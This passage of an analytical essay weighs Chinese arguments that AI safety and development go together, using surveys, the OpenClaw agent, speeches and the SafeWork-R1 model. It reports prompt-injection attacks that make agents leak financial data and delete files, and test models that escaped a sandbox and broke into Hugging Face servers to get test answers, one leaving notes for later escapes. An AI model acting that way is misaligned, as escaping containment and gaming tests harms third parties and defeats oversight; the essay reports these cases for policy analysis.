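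Several of these speakers gain if people believe them. Qi's company sells security, and in his March essay he wrote that the new "intelligent economy" was releasing enormous demand for it. In June he told a Beijing conference that the cybersecurity market grows in step with digitalisation (Li, 2026, *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives*). China's internet regulator supervises Lu's association, according to Mint, so Lu is in effect defending his supervisor's work. Wu promotes his own theory of how to build security into AI systems. Yao, Zhou and Zeng have milder, mostly institutional interests. Yao runs a centre on global AI governance, Zhou wants more law in the field he studies, and Zeng directs research centres on AI ethics and long-term AI.

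The claim may still be true, and Qi's business is some evidence for it, since customers pay him. But the speakers assert the link between safety and adoption far more often than they measure it, so the case for it has to rest on other evidence.

### What surveys show about trust and use

Three recent surveys cover both trust in AI and its use in China. Edelman, a communications company, polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025 for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). Edelman asked "How much do you trust the below technology?" and counted the top four points on a nine-point scale as trust. The University of Melbourne ran the survey for KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), and KPMG says the team used representative online panels between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Ipsos (2026) asked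 people across Asia and the Pacific whether they use AI tools even though they do not always trust them.

| Survey | What it measured in China | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman | Trust in AI | 87% |
| Edelman | Feelings about the growing use of AI | 54% embrace it, 10% reject it |
| Edelman | Employees who use AI at work at least weekly | 60% |
| KPMG | Willingness to trust AI | 68% |
| KPMG | Employees who intentionally use AI at work | 93% |
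| KPMG | Belief that current safeguards are sufficient | 69% |
| KPMG | Experience or observation of negative outcomes | 51% |
| Ipsos | Use of AI tools without always trusting them | 79% |

The Ipsos figure, the highest in the region, does not necessarily contradict Edelman's. Someone can trust a colleague without *always* trusting them, and Edelman counted anyone above the midpoint of its scale as trusting. All three surveys also depend on what people in China will tell a pollster, and Edelman left out its question about trust in government leaders there.

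Edelman's data give the trust premise some support. Across the five countries combined, trusting AI raised the likelihood of being an enthusiastic adopter by about 16 per cent, after allowing for other factors. Trust mattered even more for agents. Among people who trusted AI, 67 per cent said they would be comfortable letting it manage their finances in the near future, compared with 11 per cent of those who distrusted it.

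However, trust in AI may be as much a result of use as a cause of it. Edelman compared employees in Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States who said that generative AI had greatly helped them find solutions at work with those who had noticed no effect. Trust was 26 to 46 points higher in the first group. If people come to trust AI because it is useful, a company might attract more people by making its product better than by making it safer.

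The evidence for China is thinner. Edelman found fewer than 100 people there who distrusted AI, too few to compare with those who trusted it. Comparisons between countries don't support the premise very well either. In Brazil, 67 per cent of people trusted AI, against 87 per cent in China, yet 61 per cent of Brazilian employees used it weekly at work, practically the same share as in China. Trust was far lower in Germany, Britain and the United States, and so was weekly use, at 37 or 38 per cent. Perhaps widespread distrust holds back adoption, but trust beyond a certain level adds little.

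KPMG's results support the same conclusion. Half the Chinese respondents had experienced or seen AI do some harm, and 62 per cent reported inaccurate results, but almost all employees used it. At work, 78 per cent had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56 per cent had broken their employer's policies in using AI. These employees were not waiting for more safety before they used it. Some people who rarely use AI may be. Among Edelman's Chinese respondents who used it less than once a month, 43 per cent gave trust or the handling of their data as a reason, while 40 per cent lacked interest or access.

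The premise also assumes that actual safety leads to trust, a link that none of these surveys measured. Users cannot inspect a model and may trust it because their friends do, or because past technology turned out well. With 69 per cent already satisfied with the safeguards, few customers might notice if a developer improved them.

### The spread of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a harder case for the premise because people adopted it while its security problems were public. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as free, open-source software. The user chooses a model, and OpenClaw gives it a memory, instructions for breaking a goal into steps, and access to the user's email, calendar, messages and files. This access lets the agent do real work for its owner, but it also lets attackers misuse the agent if they can trick it. In a "prompt injection" attack, a criminal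 hides instructions on a web page and the agent follows them. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) describes agents that attackers had tricked into uploading financial data and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and others that deleted emails and code.

None of this stopped people from installing OpenClaw. On a Friday in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have its engineers install the software on their laptops. Installers charged 500 yuan for a home visit. In mid-March, the security company SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. One programmer in Beijing began installing the software as a sideline and within weeks had more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders.

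China's computer emergency response agency warned about OpenClaw while people were rushing to adopt it. Its alert on 10 March covered weak default settings that could let an intruder take full control of a machine. Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, add that misuse had already caused serious problems. On 22 March the agency published safety guidelines with what appears to be Lu Wei's association, listed under a slightly different English name (Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). By then, many installations were directly exposed to the public internet. Qi had written that same month that AI could not move forward without security, but a great many people were already adopting it without adequate protection.

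A defender of the precondition claim has two decent answers. The first is that some users did change their minds. Cao and Jiang, in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, found sellers offering to remove the software, including one in Shanghai who charged 299 yuan and had completed more than ten jobs. That is few compared with 7,000 orders for installation, though the two sellers may not be typical. The better answer is that institutions behaved differently from individuals. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, officials told state enterprises and government agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, and several schools banned it. This fits Wu's distinction fairly well. Losing an inbox is a minor setback for a student, but a bank or a power company is accountable to others for its mistakes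 and has much more reason to wait.

OpenClaw later faded in China, but apparently not because of safety. By September the United States had more installations than China, and Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) cites a Chinese technology outlet's explanation that the software was hard to use and the fees for running models were high. The case is limited evidence about the wider public, because 85,000 installations is a tiny number in a country of 1.4 billion people and enthusiasts tolerate more risk than the people who follow them. But it shows that a risky product can spread quickly among its first users, who can create a security problem before anyone has fixed the product.

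### Accidents, clampdowns and clear rules

The same episode is the best recent Chinese test of the premise about accidents, and gives it partial support. There were victims and the authorities reacted, but they mostly issued advice and limited their bans to the state sector. An institute under the industry ministry began work on standards for such agents. In early May, two months after the alarm, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions that encouraged the safe use of agents, with conditions attached, and listed nineteen settings for them.

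Small accidents may therefore do little to slow an industry that the state wants to grow. A disaster could slow it, as Fukushima slowed the nuclear industry. The premise that accidents hold back development is much more plausible for an AI accident that kills people than for one that deletes someone's emails. The argument then mainly supports preventing disasters, and gives a company far less reason to fix the ordinary faults that make up most of its daily safety work.

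The state can also push adoption directly. Its AI Plus programme, which aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, sets penetration targets for new-generation intelligent devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Officials and managers with targets to meet may install AI even if their staff don't trust it.

Mint offers a sensible argument for the premise about clear rules, suggesting that clearer boundaries may lower the risk that a company builds its whole business on a practice Beijing later forbids. Li Qiangzhi, whose institute is drafting the agent standards, told Mint that targeted rules for fields such as health care and education are meant to support deployment there. Yao discusses China's rules alongside its more than 4,500 AI companies and nearly 249 million users of registered generative AI services. But regulation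 may have contributed nothing to the industry's growth, and none of these sources shows that a particular rule led to a particular investment.

Chinese rules are also less clear than the premise requires. Zhang Yi, the political adviser who called them scattered, points to gaps in liability for accidents involving self-driving cars. Courts have decided cases on AI-generated voices and copyright, but he doubts that those rulings can serve as general rules yet. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, says that trying to write perfect rules early in a technology's life is unrealistic and could stifle the technology. If she is right, investors will face some uncertainty for years.

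Clear rules also have drawbacks. Mint notes that compliance favours wealthy companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and that testing requirements delayed some launches at first. The larger difficulty is that rules can be clear without requiring safety. A company would be equally certain of its position under a short, precise law that permitted nearly everything. The argument from clarity therefore supports predictable government, but it supports safety only if the rules require it.

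### Disasters whose costs fall on others

Even if all three premises were sound, they would support some kinds of safety more than others. Customers pay for protection that they can see and that benefits them. The growth areas that Li (2026) lists for the Chinese security industry, such as data protection and tools for detecting staff misconduct, mostly protect the organisation that buys them. A buyer has no similar reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Companies can overlook even their own losses. Jan Wuppermann of NTT Data told Gordon that firms often fail to measure hidden costs such as security breaches, which later appear as extra staffing or delays.

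Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs 100 billion yuan. The expected loss is 100 million yuan a year. If the developer is worth 5 billion yuan, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only 5 million. A safety measure that halves the risk would save the country an expected 50 million yuan a year and the developer 2.5 million. If the measure costs 20 million a year, it is worthwhile for the country but not for a developer that has to pay for it.

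Supporters of the precondition claim can reply that a disaster would bring a clampdown on the whole industry, so every developer has a stake in preventing one. That raises the benefit of the measure, but competitors share the benefit, so each would like the others to pay for it. The third-party tests that Dong recommends would not make a customer care about harm to strangers either.

The more promising reply is that the state can create the incentive for safety that the market does not. If it makes safety a condition of sale or makes developers liable for damage, a company that spends on prevention no longer loses out to one that does not. Wu wants AI to copy the car industry, with credible safety tests that set a standard for regulators to enforce and companies to meet. This is a good answer in principle, though it means accepting that companies may have to be forced to invest in safety.

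China has done this more for some risks than for others. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) finds that its rules mostly target political and social dangers, such as fake videos of leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan and chatbots that make people dependent on them. Developers must register most new public-facing models and put them through many tests before release. Users would not have paid for much of this, so the state can clearly impose safety that the market does not reward. Chan sees only limited signs of similar attention to large-scale threats. Among these, cyberattacks have received the most attention, partly because of the offensive cyber capabilities of recent American models, and officials have begun to speak about loss of control.

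Wu's own analysis suggests why the car industry may be a difficult example to follow. He argues that better data and training cannot remove the uncertainty about where an AI system's safe limits lie. He also thinks that staged attacks, a standard way to test computer security, miss most AI failures because no attacker causes them. Car regulators can learn from frequent crashes, but a regulator setting a standard to prevent a disaster that has never happened has no such record. An AI model could therefore pass every available test and still be dangerous.

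The state also has mixed motives. While national agencies were preparing their warnings about OpenClaw, Shenzhen's Longgang district was offering up to 10 million yuan to one-person companies, and the city of Wuxi was offering up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs using the software in robotics and industry. Local officials competing to attract a new industry have some of the same reasons as a company to put off safety.

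Zeng's 2023 statement contains a reason for prevention that avoids most of these difficulties. He wrote that safety serves development, but also that developers are obliged to ensure that AI does not threaten human survival, and that people have a right to know about such risks. That obligation would hold even if safety did nothing for sales, investment or growth. By February 2026, in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he was arguing that safety should be the top priority in work on superintelligence.

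## The argument that development makes safety possible

The capacity claim has a slogan, 不发展才是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity". *对话龚克* (2026), which the Chinese business outlet Caixin published on 28 October, uses it as a headline. It is an interview with Gong Ke, who directs an institute on strategies for developing AI in China. Gong argued that people cannot demand absolute safety and stand still, much as Xi had warned in 2016 about absolute security. He wanted engineers to build ethical rules into their designs and monitor models for as long as they are in use. The slogan uses *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, so it may refer to accidents, foreign enemies or both.

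Other Chinese speakers make a weaker claim that sounds similar. Chen Gang, Party secretary of the Guangxi region, told AI ministers from China and Southeast Asia on 17 September 2026 that risk is no reason to give up developing AI, and Phoenix's news site lists this among the meeting's five points of consensus. In Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, a computer scientist who advises the government on AI strategy, said that development comes first and that fears alone do not justify curbs on AI. According to the Russian news site Sia.ru, he would restrict only systems that might change their own goals or exceed their design limits. Gao has thought about such systems for years, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls his paper and later lectures an early sign that influential Chinese scientists were considering catastrophic risks.

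Chen and Gao were saying that danger does not justify stopping. The slogan goes further, because it makes stopping the greater danger. People defend it with three arguments:

- A country that lags in AI depends on its rivals and is exposed to pressure from them.
- Defending against attackers who use AI takes strong AI.
- Researchers can study the dangers of advanced systems only if they have such systems.

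### Dependence on rivals

Lu Chuanying argues for staying in the leading group on the grounds that the leaders in AI use better technology to win markets, which strengthens them further, while latecomers face ever higher barriers. He adds that the United States dominates algorithms, computing power and data, and still tries to block any rival's breakthrough. The Wall Street Journal found the same fear of falling behind in Beijing in late 2025. It described a conviction that falling behind would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise, in a passage that appears in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China*.

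This fear has a basis in fact. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and Huawei, the main domestic supplier, admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet demand for AI computing equipment. The concern also predates the current debate about AI safety. Party leaders have long promised AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", but the Carnegie Endowment judged from the context that they mostly meant AI under national control, which no foreign government could switch off.

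The argument is a stronger case for developing domestic chips and software than for building more powerful models. A country that trains a mediocre model on its own chips is less exposed to foreign pressure than one that trains an excellent model on imported chips. The argument also doesn't specify when a country has caught up enough, and the country's rivals can make the same argument.

American policy contains a close counterpart. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models. His essay says American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and he wants that lead to be "as large as possible" to provide breathing room. This is a capacity claim in which being ahead gives the leader time for safety. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people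 in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Others in the United States use the point to argue against slowing down or regulating AI at all. Donald Trump said in September that a slower pace would leave the United States far behind China, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. According to Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine*, American technology companies' main argument against regulation is the fear of losing ground to China. Qian thinks much of this fear comes from misread evidence. For example, Americans often point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but China is short of advanced chips and memory, which extra electricity cannot replace.

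Whether the argument leads to a race depends on what each country wants. If China and the United States would each accept being up to six months behind, both could be satisfied, whichever was in front. If each insists on being six months ahead, at least one of them will always have a reason to speed up. Several countries can meet Lu's goal of staying in the leading group at the same time, but they cannot all have the largest possible lead, which is Amodei's goal. Even a country willing to follow has a reason to speed up if the leader is trying to widen the gap, particularly by restricting the follower's access to chips. Lu expects AI to create a "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. He still concludes that development will accelerate, and wants spending on regulation to grow with it.

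Chinese critics of a slowdown argue that it is unfair to ask a lagging country to stop. In *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, a Reuters report in French translation, Hall, Pan and Baptista describe researchers and state media arguing that slowing frontier AI development would preserve the American lead. Some commentators went further and described the slowdown proposals as an attempt to hold competitors back.

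Simple arithmetic gives this reply some support. Say the leader's models score 10 on some scale, the follower's score 8, and both improve by 2 points a year. The follower is one year behind. If both slow to 1 point a year, the gap stays at 2 points, but the follower needs two years instead of one to reach the leader's present level.

The reply shows that an equal slowdown would burden the two countries unequally, but not that continuing is safe, since a disaster caused by the follower's model would harm people just as much as one caused by the leader's. The reply would also no longer apply once China caught up. A proposal under which the leader slowed first would answer most of the objection, but Trump's remark suggests that Washington would not welcome it.

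### Defence against attackers who use AI

The defensive argument comes mostly from cybersecurity. Mika Lauhde, then head of technology at the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned in an article for Huawei's magazine, *Could fear of AI pose the biggest risk of all to humanity?* (2023), that criminals would adopt AI at full speed while everyone else waited for the last sceptic to be convinced. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told China Daily (2024) that traditional defences could not cope with attacks enhanced by AI, so defenders would need AI too. Both made the argument in institutional settings that favoured it, Zhou more directly because his company sells the defences.

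An incident in July 2026 gave the argument a much better example. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse dangerous tasks. A sandbox, or closed test environment, was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models found an unknown flaw in third-party software, got out, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for others to download. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the models broke in to get the answers to the test they were taking.

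Hugging Face did not yet know who the intruder was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring had raised the alarm, and it then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its staff first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, according to a company explanation quoted by The Stack. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), and ran it on their own machines, so no sensitive data had to leave the company.

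Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders need powerful, unrestricted models, especially open ones. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argued more cautiously, in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, that restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can get capable models anyway. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, disagreed with removing the safeguards and suggested giving trusted users more access instead, as OpenAI had just done for Hugging Face. That solves the problem for a well-known American company, but a Chinese bank or power company has less reason to expect the same access. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has warned that advanced American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure, and Chinese operators cannot rely on the makers of those models to help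 defend it.

The Hugging Face case is therefore a stronger argument for giving defenders access to a capable model they control than for developing models faster. Exame notes that GLM-5.2's advantage was control, not performance, and an American company could use it even though it wasn't built in the United States. The model also helped to reconstruct the break-in after it had happened. And the break-in would not have happened if OpenAI had not been developing and testing stronger models.

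Zhu Youping, a researcher at China's State Information Center, makes a broader case for open-weight models in HK01's *Anthropic聯手OpenAI呼籲放慢AI發展？*. He argues that outsiders can test and audit them, whereas closed models are black boxes, and that the many companies around the world running Chinese open models are "voting with their feet". His point about auditing is good, but his point about adoption is weak. CNA attributes the spread of these models to abilities close to those of American models at a lower price, which would attract customers whether or not anyone had audited them.

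The defensive argument holds only where a stronger model helps defenders more than attackers, and that can depend on how many defenders adopt it. As a rough illustration, suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year and 10 per cent succeed. A new open-weight model lets them make 2,000 attacks, but defenders who use it cut the success rate of attacks on them to 4 per cent. If every defender uses the model, successful attacks fall from 100 to 80. If only half do, they rise to 140. The rush to install OpenClaw, with many copies open to the public internet, suggests that a good share of users would be slow to use the model for defence.

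By autumn 2026, the potential benefit to attackers had grown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used. GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 out of 410 attempts, compared with 56 out of 410 for Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours tighter control of such models, but an American government testing centre had reached a similar view of GLM-5.3.

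Anthropic first gave selected developers access to a Mythos-class model so that they could find and repair flaws before a wider release, whereas Z.ai published GLM-5.3 for anyone to download, which gave attackers and defenders access at the same time. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that people can modify and redistribute such models with little oversight. The defensive argument is much stronger when defenders get a head start, but then somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, which raises the problem of China's dependence again.

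The argument is harder to make outside cybersecurity. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within days. A strong model might quickly design a vaccine against a new pathogen, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

### Learning about dangers by building the systems

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made the third argument at a press conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. He said American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may therefore perceive risks that Chinese companies cannot. In the account in The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, he said Chinese companies might therefore have to go faster until they too could "feel the risks". He added that China had to balance development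 against risk.

Xu hedged nearly every step with "maybe", but some reports left the hedges out. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, points to a New York Post version in which Chinese researchers "must" go faster. A Chinese account by the technology site Kuai Keji adds a prediction that once Chinese companies reach the American level, they will naturally come to the same judgement as American companies. Xu also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since companies that speed up will need more of the equipment Huawei sells.

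His premise is reasonable. Stan quotes Qian similarly telling the Wall Street Journal that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. But Chinese companies have already seen some of them. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) mentions a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a security test. Thorbecke concludes that going faster is the wrong answer in both the United States and China. Anyone in China who wants to study how agents evade controls can start with existing Chinese models.

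Some dangers may still appear only in stronger systems. A Chinese laboratory could learn about them from American reports, and OpenAI promised that same week to disclose unexpected behaviour by its models regularly. But the laboratory might not trust those reports. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that defining AI's risks has become a form of international competition. The American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models, Dong writes, presents the country's technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. China's description of AI safety as a global public good also serves Chinese interests, by challenging Western dominance.

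Dong's essay explains why Xu's listeners might want to see the risks for themselves, though it does not make the capacity claim. A rival's warnings are weaker evidence when they also serve the rival's interests. The same suspicion should apply to a supplier of AI chips who recommends building more powerful AI. Dong also says that interests shape how people describe risk but do not make the risk unreal, and recommends technical research and contingency plans however risk is defined. In 2025 Dong called AI risk a "blank canvas", in contrast to the measurable blast of a nuclear weapon. The break-in at Hugging Face later provided a little concrete evidence, with a victim and a log that outsiders could examine.

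The break-in also shows the limit of learning by building. OpenAI was doing roughly what Xu's argument recommends, testing a powerful model to find out how dangerous it was, and the test itself caused the harm. One of the models reportedly left notes on how later systems could escape more easily. The damage was modest and the lesson was useful, but much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to the experiment.

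At the December forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety requirements have not prevented innovation. According to the Russian news site 72news.ru, he also called AI an engineering system rather than a force of nature. The comparison with aviation suits dangers that engineers can study with tolerable losses. A manufacturer can bend a wing until it breaks on the ground, and after a crash, investigators can recover the wreckage and change the next design. The comparison would not suit a system whose first serious failure could spread worldwide or prevent people from correcting it. With that kind of danger, a laboratory that kept speeding up until it noticed the risk might notice too late.

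In Xu's argument, companies speed up only until they perceive the risks, whereas the argument from dependence sets no such limit. But perceiving the risks may not make companies slow down. American companies have acknowledged the risks and kept competing. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic released two new models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, within days of its chief executive's call for a slower pace.

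### Why loss of control seems distant

Xu was describing a belief that many people in Chinese AI share. Chan explains it through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, progress could "take off" and become too fast for people to control. Leading American companies think this point may be near. Chinese companies are working on the same technique, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they expect takeoff to be a long way off. In Chan's view, Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and they concentrate on secure supply chains and wider use of AI. To people who expect a late takeoff, slowing development to avoid a distant crisis seems to give up a lot for little benefit.

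Chan also describes the best Chinese models as nearly as powerful as the American ones. That can still be compatible with a distant takeoff, because training one strong model takes far less computing power than running thousands of copies as researchers and testing their ideas.

Skepticism about the technology has probably also made the risk of losing control of AI seem more distant. People who doubt that a model can do useful office work are unlikely to worry that it will escape human control. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the CAC, as saying that large models are overhyped and still some way from being real production tools. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop artificial general intelligence, has called the field exciting on the surface and chaotic in substance.

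Not everyone shares this belief. In October 2026 Zhou Hongyi told the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost that loss of control is inevitable. He joked that a company would now be embarrassed to call its model a general intelligence unless it had lost control of the model or caught it hacking. Thorbecke cites Qian's view that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. The third version of China's AI safety framework, published in September, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether it could exceed human control.

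A shortage of chips also delays some dangers more than others. It may well postpone takeoff, which needs a huge amount of computing power, but it did not stop Z.ai from nearly matching Mythos at attacking a browser. Qian points out that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on a broad index of capability over the past year. A developer can therefore remain behind in general ability while almost catching up in one dangerous skill, and if it judges risk by general ability, it will underestimate the risk from that skill.

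If the general gap closes too, the arguments for the capacity claim will no longer support the same policy. More and better Chinese chips would reduce dependence on the United States, but they would also bring takeoff closer. Chinese companies would then be able to feel the risks, and by Xu's reasoning speeding up would have served its purpose. Concern about dependence would still be a reason to continue, because a country that has just drawn level can fall behind again. Beijing would have to decide whether being level was enough. Qian could not get anyone in Washington to say whether being ahead was enough.

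## The technical claim that safety and capability can advance together

Beijing would have a much easier choice about how fast to develop AI if the same technical work made models both safer and more capable. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, have tried to put this idea into practice. They proposed a rule for how safety and capability should grow, then trained a model to show that developers can follow it.

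### The diagonal and its two lines

In their position paper *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) picture AI development as a path on a chart, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A good path follows the 45-degree diagonal. "Law" here means a rule that developers ought to follow, and the paper doesn't claim that AI has developed this way. Yang and colleagues placed the AI of late 2024 below the diagonal because they thought safety lagged far behind capability.

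A model below the diagonal has capabilities that its developers don't know how to make safe. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the laboratory's technical report on the model of that name, describes this problem in language models, which still produced harmful or false content when a request was ambiguous or a user tried to trick them. It also reports that the gap between capability and safety was often widening as the models improved.

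A model above the diagonal is safer than its abilities require. *R²AI* (2025), which restates the law, accepts brief departures from the line but argues that staying above it may stall innovation unnecessarily, while staying below it raises the risk of catastrophe.

These two mistakes have very different consequences. A laboratory that spends a year above the diagonal may lose a year of progress, but a year below it may lead to a disaster. A developer unsure of its position would therefore do better to aim somewhat above the diagonal, though the law does not recommend this. The law's caution about excessive safety resembles Xi's 2016 warning against absolute security.

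Yang and colleagues put their red lines, which AI should never cross, at the lower right of the chart, where models are very capable but not very safe. A yellow line serves as an early warning, so that developers can act before a model reaches a red line.

To use the chart, a developer has to know where its model falls on it, but Yang and colleagues give no unit or scale for either axis. A model that scores 80 out of 100 on both a capability test and a safety test lies on the diagonal. If the developer switches to a harder safety test and the model scores 40, the line from the chart's origin to the model rises at 27 degrees instead of 45, even though the model hasn't changed. A harder capability test that also gave it 40 would put it back on the diagonal.

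"Rising at the same rate" has a similar problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete in half of its attempts doubles about every seven months. A safety score of 50 per cent can double only once, and the law does not specify how many points of safety should match a doubling of task length.

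### The three layers of the Causal Ladder

Yang and colleagues also sort safety methods into three layers, which they call the Causal Ladder. They took the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished between noticing that two things occur together, predicting the effect of an intervention, and working out what would have happened otherwise.

The lowest layer is *approximate alignment*, in which developers train a model to behave as people would like. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to give answers that the second one scores highly. The alignment is approximate because the model has learned what approved answers look like and may go wrong on requests unlike those in its training.

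Methods in the *intervenable* layer let people or other programs correct a model while it is working. SafeWork-R1 does this automatically. At each step the model generates four ways to continue its answer, and separate scoring models rate each one for safety, values and knowledge. Another program weights the ratings based on the user's request.

Leaving out values for simplicity, suppose a refusal scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for knowledge, while a detailed answer scores 0.2 and 0.9. If the request looks dangerous, safety might get a weight of 0.8 and knowledge 0.2. The refusal then scores 0.76 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) and the detailed answer 0.34, so the model refuses. With the weights reversed, it gives the detailed answer. On 1,000 of the laboratory's own safety prompts, this method raised the average score from 77.1 to 93.8. Accuracy on factual questions also rose, from 49.2 to 54.3 per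 cent. The method uses extra computing power every time someone uses the model, because it has to propose and score four continuations.

The top layer is *reflectable*. A system at this level would examine its own reasoning and revise it, for instance by using an internal simulation, called a world model, to compare the likely results of different actions. SafeWork-R1 may show an early form of this. When given a picture of a snowboarder doing a trick in a city and asked how to improve balance, it gave tips on stance and then warned the user to check that the site was safe and legal. The laboratory also found moments when the model's internal state became much more informative about what a safe answer would be, often around words such as "avoid" and "remember". But a model can learn to produce cautious words at the right moment without examining its goals.

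The ladder is useful for organising research. It doesn't supply the missing scale, because it gives no way to compare how much safety methods from the top and bottom layers provide.

### Training SafeWork-R1

The laboratory built SafeWork-R1 to show that developers can follow the law. Its base model was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that handles text and images. Training had four stages:

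1. The researchers fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions, many of which came from more capable models.
2. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from the scores it receives. They trained general ability first, and then safety, values and general ability together.
3. They rewarded shorter reasoning. The method sorts the model's attempts at a question by length, raising the reward for the shorter half and lowering it for the longer half.
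4. They taught the model to search for information and to say how confident it was in its answer.

Three "verifiers", models trained to grade answers, provided much of the scoring. One graded answers for safety, one for values, and one for knowledge. The developers trained the knowledge verifier to mark down lucky guesses.

*SafeWork-R1* says that its second stage trains the model on difficult reasoning before safety because models tend to lose their safety training when the order is reversed. But it also says that capability itself helps safety, since a more capable model understands instructions better and is less likely to give an unsafe answer in a complicated situation.

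The third stage gives some of the best support for the claim that safety and capability can advance together. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and this text often contains harmful material even when the final answer is safe. When trained to be brief, the model did better on safety and values, and it also reasoned more accurately within a limited length.

### What the scores show

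The laboratory reports that SafeWork-R1 beat its base model by an average of 46.54 per cent on safety benchmarks "without compromising general capabilities", citing an average gain of 13.45 per cent on seven general benchmarks. Wang (2025) concludes in a summary of *SafeWork-R1* that safety and capability do not have to trade off against each other.

The 46.54 per cent is a relative gain, which looks larger than the change in points. The average on the four tests in the main safety comparison rose 25.8 points, from 63.4 to 89.2. The average on five reasoning tests rose from 61.2 to 68.9, and half of that gain came from a single set of Olympiad problems. Both improvements are still large. SafeWork-R1 also answered 99.2 per cent of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, compared with 91.2 per cent for the base model, so it did not get its safety score by refusing everything.

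SafeWork-R1 is clearly worse than its base model at following instructions. It scored 74.9 per cent on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly four paragraphs. The base model scored 86.3 per cent. The laboratory calls this "no significant drop", but the 11.4-point decline is larger than the average gain in reasoning. The claim "without compromising general capabilities" therefore holds for average reasoning but not for following instructions.

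The same scores show how much the AI-45° Law depends on the choice of test. The table uses each model's average score on the five reasoning tests as its capability and gives its angle under two safety measures.

| Model | Capability | Four safety tests | Angle | Tests of values | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.2 | 63.4 | 46° | 49.9 | 39° |
| SafeWork-R1 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 52° | 64.9 | 43° |

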